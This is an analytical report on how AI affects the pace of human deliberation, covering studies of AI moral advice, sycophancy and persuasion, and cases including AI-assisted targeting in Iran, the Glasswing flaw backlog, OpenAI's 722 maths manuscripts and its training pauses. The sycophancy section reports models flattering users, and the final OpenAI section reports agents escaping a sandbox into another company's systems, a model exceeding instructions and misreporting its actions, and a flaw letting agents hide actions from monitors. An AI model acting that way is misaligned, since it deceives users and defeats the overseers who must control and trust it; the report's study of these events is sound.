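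*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a comparison that dealt with one of these problems. The researchers took 20 questions from Appiah's column and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave GPT-4 an example of his writing so that its answers would sound similar. Their raters included a panel of ethics experts, some of them pastors. People in the study also trusted AI's ethical advice more after seeing more of it. They may have found it helpful or just got used to it, so their growing trust isn't evidence that the advice is good.

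None of these ratings measures how the advice affects the person with the dilemma. Someone could ignore an excellent answer, or read a mediocre one and think of something that settles the question. To see whether AI speeds up deliberation, researchers have to study the judgments people make after getting advice.

### Whether advice improves judgments or just moves them

When asked whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on how the question was worded. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* describes an early experiment in which 1,851 Americans were each shown one answer or the other. Their judgments tended to follow the advice they saw. The analysis included only the 767 participants who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice afterwards, so the result may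 not apply to people who read less carefully.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. The researchers had GPT-4o write advice for keeping the promise and advice for taking the extra money. They randomly assigned 189 people to see one kind of advice or the other on six such dilemmas. The two groups' answers differed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

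It made no significant difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In a second experiment, 490 people tried out an adviser that the researchers had made either helpful or absurd. The absurd version told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the absurd adviser much lower than the helpful one, but when both then gave the same laptop advice, the absurd one influenced participants just as much.

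In the third experiment, the AI gave good reasons, no reasons or obviously terrible reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons did, but terrible reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge whether each piece of advice seems good enough, and defer to it if it does.

Another possible explanation is that a bare recommendation may prompt people to remember reasons they already accept, since most people can easily think of reasons to keep a promise to an uncle. They would then still be reflecting, but without the AI's help. The experiment can't rule this out. It would be useful to repeat it with less familiar dilemmas, where people would have more to learn from the AI's reasons.

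Under either explanation, AI changed people's judgments in these experiments rather than improving them. The same model moved people towards generosity or selfishness depending on its instructions, and those shifts can't both be improvements on the same question. If a person accepts whichever advice AI gives her first, she decides faster only because she stops deliberating early.

### Advice that flatters

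Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models for *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

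The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each talked to an AI for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their own life. Those whose model tended to take their side came away feeling about 25% more in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those whose model didn't. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people read about a conflict and imagined being the person at fault.

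The flattering model may have worked partly by leaving out the other person's side. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that it mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A villager who asks an AI about a boundary quarrel with her neighbour might therefore become more certain after considering less, and this could feel to her just like thinking the matter through.

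People also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. This is a serious problem for studies that use ratings to measure the quality of advice, because the answers that made people more self-righteous scored higher. It is less of a problem for the comparison with Appiah, where raters were judging other people's dilemmas and had no reason to want to be told they were right. It matters a lot for companies that train models on their users' ratings, because training can amplify a small preference for flattery.

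These experiments compared two kinds of AI, so they don't show how AI advice compares with thinking alone or talking to a friend. A friend might flatter too, and the less agreeable model may have helped people see their quarrel more fairly than they would have by themselves. The results also concern intentions people stated immediately after the conversation. They show that an adviser's behaviour can change a judgment in a single conversation, but not that AI advice necessarily makes people worse at resolving conflicts. Newer models may also flatter less than those in the study, which included GPT-4o.

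### Quick changes of opinion

Persuasion experiments have produced the fastest changes of mind on record in this field, but these are not evidence of faster deliberation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

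The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, they moved people 8.3 points towards the position on a 100-point scale. AI moved people 4.6 points further. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

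AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how to beat it. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it.

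Across types of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to think of objections.

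The researchers recontacted the participants in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated their opinions again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The change of opinion per conversation doesn't show whether people reached a better view, because the researchers chose the side that the AI argued for. About six-sevenths of the change was also gone within a year. If someone had used the change right after the conversations to measure how fast people deliberate, AI would have seemed to speed up deliberation by a factor of about 1.8 (12.9/7.3).

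People may have forgotten the arguments, so the fading doesn't prove that they reconsidered and rejected them. A lasting change wouldn't have proved that they deliberated well either, because people can hold a badly reasoned opinion for life. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that this kind of conversation might leave people better informed than ordinary political campaigning does, because some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. To test this, researchers would need to measure what people learned.

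A brief change of mind can still have lasting consequences. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. Four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, but the charity had already received the money. Similarly, an AI campaign the day before a referendum could change the result even if its effect on voters soon faded.

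### Helping people reflect, or doing it for them

Many philosophers welcome AI moral advisers. Landes and colleagues describe proposals for systems that would point out a user's biases or ask her Socratic questions, so that she examines her beliefs and reaches her own conclusion. People already look for this kind of help from friends, books and sermons. A person can recognise a good reason whatever its source, just as she can learn from someone she dislikes.

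On this view, AI could make reflection faster and fairer. Someone who must decide by tomorrow whether to put her father in a nursing home can't usually consult an ethicist, but she can ask an AI what she may have overlooked. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could also coach people before a public meeting by asking questions that help them work out and express what they think. A farmer who knows why a valley matters to him but has never written a formal submission might gain more from this coaching than a lawyer would.

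Some evidence suggests that short conversations with an AI can have lasting benefits. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which talking to an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, with no significant rebound after two months. Whether a conspiracy happened is a question of fact, so the study doesn't show that AI improves value judgment. But many value judgments rest on false beliefs, and correcting those beliefs sooner would improve those judgments.

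The opposing view is that people will let AI do the reflecting. Many philosophers think it is worse to rely on someone else's judgment about morality than about physics. A person who accepts that eating meat is wrong only because her priest says so may have a true belief, but she doesn't understand why it is true and can't apply it sensibly to a case the priest never mentioned. If she asks an AI every time, she also loses the practice that would help her notice when the AI is wrong. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special form of intelligence than to use it to become cognitively enhanced. For example, a fund manager could send the villagers a brilliant defence of a compensation plan but be unable to answer questions about it.

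The experiments on advice fit this worry rather well. People followed recommendations given without reasons as readily as recommendations given with good reasons, trusted an adviser that flattered them, and rarely noticed false claims. But most of these experiments gave people a verdict or an argument for one side, which makes deferring easy. Most philosophers who favour AI advice have a different kind of adviser in mind.

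The disagreement is therefore largely about what people can do once the AI is gone, which researchers could measure. They could give one group an AI's verdict on a dilemma, give a second group only questions from an AI, and have a third think alone for the same length of time. A month later, everyone would face a new but related dilemma without help, and judges with varied moral views would assess their reasoning. If the group that got questions did better than the group that thought alone, AI would have improved their reflection. If the group that got verdicts did worse than the group that thought alone, AI would have replaced some of their reflection. Both could easily happen, in which case a lot would depend on which adviser people prefer, and the popularity of the flattering model is a reason to doubt they would choose the one that helps them reflect.

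### Which parts of deliberation get shorter

| Part of deliberation | Effect of AI on the time it takes | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a group statement | Seconds instead of several minutes | Whether AI would also beat professional mediators |
| Summarising opinions | Much shorter, especially for large groups | Whether summaries of thousands of opinions are accurate |
| Finding common ground | Shorter, because drafting is faster | Whether the agreement lasts |
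| Gathering and checking facts | Probably shorter, but the Habermas Machine doesn't do it | Whether people can spot AI's mistakes |
| Hearing the people affected | Little change if participants still read, write and respond | Whether they would accept AI representatives |
| Living with a decision | No change | Whether AI can predict how people will feel |
| Giving consent | Untested | Whether people accept a decision they reached quickly |

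The first three rows contain most of the encouraging results, but the tasks they cover may account for a small part of a long deliberation. Tessler and colleagues mention a public consultation on how the United States should allocate donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other members of the public discussed how to weigh considerations such as medical urgency and the number of years a recipient could expect to gain. The process produced a widely praised system that takes account of ten factors, but it took 20 years. If drafting and summarising had taken two of those years, making them instant would still have left 18, an overall speedup of only about 1.1 times.

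Much of the remaining time may have gone to delays that AI or better organisation could remove, but some of it probably went to things that can't be hurried, such as letting patients who disagreed come to trust each other. The Habermas Machine keeps participants apart, which lets them speak freely and stops the loudest person from dominating. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this also prevents participants from building trust and empathy face to face, and that nobody yet knows how much that affects whether people go on accepting the result. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in the magazine Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen human relationships rather than bypass them.

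The time people need to consent probably depends on what they are giving up. Five strangers can approve a paragraph about the voting age in 15 minutes because they give up nothing by approving it. Villagers who agree to let a reservoir cover their homes may want to talk to their children, visit the new site and see whether the government keeps its first promises. A family might agree in March to move and discover by November that they can't bear to live so far from the graveyard. An AI system might be able to warn them, but they would have to live there until November to find out whether the warning was right.

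## Cases where action ran ahead of judgment

When people act before they have thought a decision through, the cause may be missing feedback, a shortage of human time, or a choice not to deliberate. One way to tell these apart is to ask what would have changed with another month. If people still couldn't have recognised a good answer, feedback was missing. If they would have finished checking, they were short of time. If they could have taken the month but didn't want it, they chose not to deliberate. More than one cause can apply, as was probably true in the best-known case of 2026.

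### Military targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to help analysts search drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it now combines satellite images with other intelligence, identifies targets and gives commanders options for striking them.

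Sources disagree about the total after a month. O'Connor gives 13,000, while Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) cites the Trump administration's figure of 11,000 on the 32nd day.

The accounts disagree much more about how much AI sped up planning. Democracy Now! quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, who says that planning about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person has now planned twice as many in two weeks. That would cut the labour per target by a factor of 1,300 to 2,600. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press investigations, says that about 20 people now do in hours what once took 2,000 analysts weeks. The two accounts can hardly describe the same task, since the second starts with at least 20 times as many people as the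 first.

Neither figure is an acceleration factor, because neither account shows that the quality of the targets stayed the same. Sankar's company also sells the software. Much of the work behind the first day's strikes was probably done long before the war. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that US Central Command has built up its target list over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise it. He writes that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed sites already on the list.

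The only estimates of the time available to review targets are unofficial. Albergotti writes that human reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

Newsmax cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. At that pace, ten lawyers each working 12 hours a day could spend about 14 to 24 minutes on each target. That may be enough time to review a strike on a radar station in the desert, but not one on a command post under a block of flats.

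More lawyers could find out how many people live in the flats. But the law of war also forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage, and no test shows how many deaths are excessive. So for some targets the reviewers lack both time and feedback.

The deadliest known mistake was a simpler one, a strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab on the first day. O'Connor reports 156 deaths, including 120 children, while Democracy Now! says more than 170 people died. In late November the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings of its investigation.

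Accounts also differ on whether AI contributed. O'Connor describes press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say failed to notice new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images and missed public information about the school that an internet search could have found.

By the standards of war, it is easy to tell whether a building is a school, so missing feedback doesn't explain the mistake. Lack of time explains only part of it. Money.bg reports that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, so the mistake may have gone unnoticed for nine years before there was any time pressure.

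There is better evidence of a choice. According to Money.bg, a former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the administration had cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get AI tools with features to prevent it because they rarely ask for them. AI can speed up checking as well as striking, and a system that compared old and recent images of every target might have caught the mistake in Minab.

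By the time President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, hours before the bombing began, the military could no longer easily comply. He gave the order because the company wouldn't lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Money.bg reports that the Pentagon kept using Claude in Maven because it depended on the model too heavily to stop in the middle of a war.

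Missing feedback seems to matter more in decisions about the war as a whole. In March the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI helped leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, he was telling Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". The war was still going on in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Commanders can count every evening how many targets they have hit, but it takes months to see whether the strikes have achieved anything. People who disagree about what the war is for will also disagree about whether it was worth fighting.

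This kind of failure can happen without AI. O'Connor notes that American leaders made similar remarks about running out of targets in Korea and Afghanistan.

### Software flaws that nobody has fixed yet

In computer security, fixing flaws fell behind finding them, though the results of both can be checked. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models to find security flaws. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that in the project's early months, maintainers of the affected open-source software had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed to them. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

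By September, Anthropic's Glasswing project had produced 26,153 findings, of which 202 were marked as fixed (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the count two months later.

| Stage on November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by AI | 37,966 |
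| Entered in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

In those two months, AI produced nearly 800 new findings for every additional fix. Some recent fixes may be missing from the ledger, because Anthropic had earlier gone more than three months without updating it.

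The maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. The figure for all findings was only about 0.6%, which understates their speed because nobody had told them about most of the flaws. The first backlog was at Anthropic, which said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything, which moves the work of checking them from Anthropic to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real. Both figures could be accurate. Programmers have been looking for flaws in curl for many years, and when few real flaws are left, a larger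 share of what even a good search finds will be false alarms.

The public figures also leave out much of the project's success. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own software without the results appearing in the ledger. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Unlike many open-source projects, Mozilla has paid staff to do this work, so the size of the backlog probably depends as much on who is available to do it as on how hard it is.

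The backlog has apparently done little harm so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its counts come from public records.

Hardly anyone disputes that a hole in a bank's software should be closed, and programmers can test whether a patch closes it. One step still fell behind another, as it did with code review at Anthropic, so missing feedback can't be the only reason this happens. In this case, people mainly lacked time.

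### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, that an unreleased model had largely produced. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Major results usually need months or years of expert review, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Even if each manuscript took only 40 hours to assess, one specialist would need about 14 years of full-time work to get through them all. Specialists can divide the work, but few people know enough to assess any given manuscript.

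Machine checking helps with part of this. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. Mistakes are much easier to miss in results without one. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in an argument that two of them depended on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

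A lack of quick feedback explains some of the delay for the unverified results. OpenAI says it will add more Lean versions, so this part of the gap may close fairly soon.

But a proof can pass Lean without people understanding it. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, came with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that this proof doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution. If so, Lean had checked a different proof from the one mathematicians were struggling to read.

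Other papers were hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

Mathematicians also have to use research judgment to decide which results matter. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted called the release the start of a process, in which people still need time to understand the work and connect it to what they already know. They need this time even when a proof is certainly correct. This involves no dispute about values, so it is further evidence that execution can outpace judgment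 without one.

OpenAI could have made the queue shorter. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks it should have announced the verified manuscripts first. But holding results back has drawbacks too. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics underlying particle physics. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists checks it. The Hindustan Times article reports complaints about both the flood of unreadable papers and the secrecy. These complaints are consistent, because five people can check only so much and others can't check proofs that are private or unreadable.

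### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI is also the clearest recent case of a company slowing execution so that review could catch up. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. In response, it paused frontier AI training in August (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*). In September, it paused a second time and cancelled a release.

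| What OpenAI held back | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and concern about Astra | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | The same | Until August 28 |
| Training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access in September | 11 days |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions in tests | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later |

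The August 28 date comes from OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and the 11-day figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

AI helped keep the September pause short. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on October 1. It announced this only on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

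The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was harder. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Tests can measure how often a model exceeds its instructions. Deciding how often is too often is a value judgment about how much risk users and outsiders should bear for a more useful model, and OpenAI made that judgment internally. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra rather than with the shelved version.

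These decisions suggest that a company can wait despite competition. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned release while its rivals carried on. But the training pauses came only after its agents had escaped, and the second ended once OpenAI had made its repairs. Eleven days was enough to find and close holes in a network, but people outside the company hardly had time to consider whether it should be training such models at all.

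### What case reports leave out

All of these cases made the news, mostly because something had gone wrong. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would have taken the school in Minab off the target list if they had recognised it. Reviewers may have removed other schools in time, perhaps with AI's help, but the news doesn't usually cover strikes that never happen, or maintainers who receive good reports and fix the problems quickly. So these cases can't show whether action runs ahead of judgment more often than it used to.

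These cases also rarely show what would have happened without AI. Three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts is about 0.4%, and counting the 14 revisions brings it to 2.4%. The rate for 722 new papers by human mathematicians might be higher or lower, and their mistakes can also take years to surface. In Minab, an old list and a slower campaign might have led to the same strike a week later. In 1988, the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, with no AI involved.

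*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, compared American strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced the AI targeting system Maven there. Civilian harm increased, and the analysis found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This comparison is more informative than a single disaster, but the military may also have changed how often it struck, whom it targeted or who had to approve a strike, and any of these could have increased the harm.

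To separate AI's effect from such changes, investigators would need records from comparable units with and without the system, showing how long reviewers spent on each target, how many they rejected and who was later found to have died. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and an army that doesn't check won't have those records.
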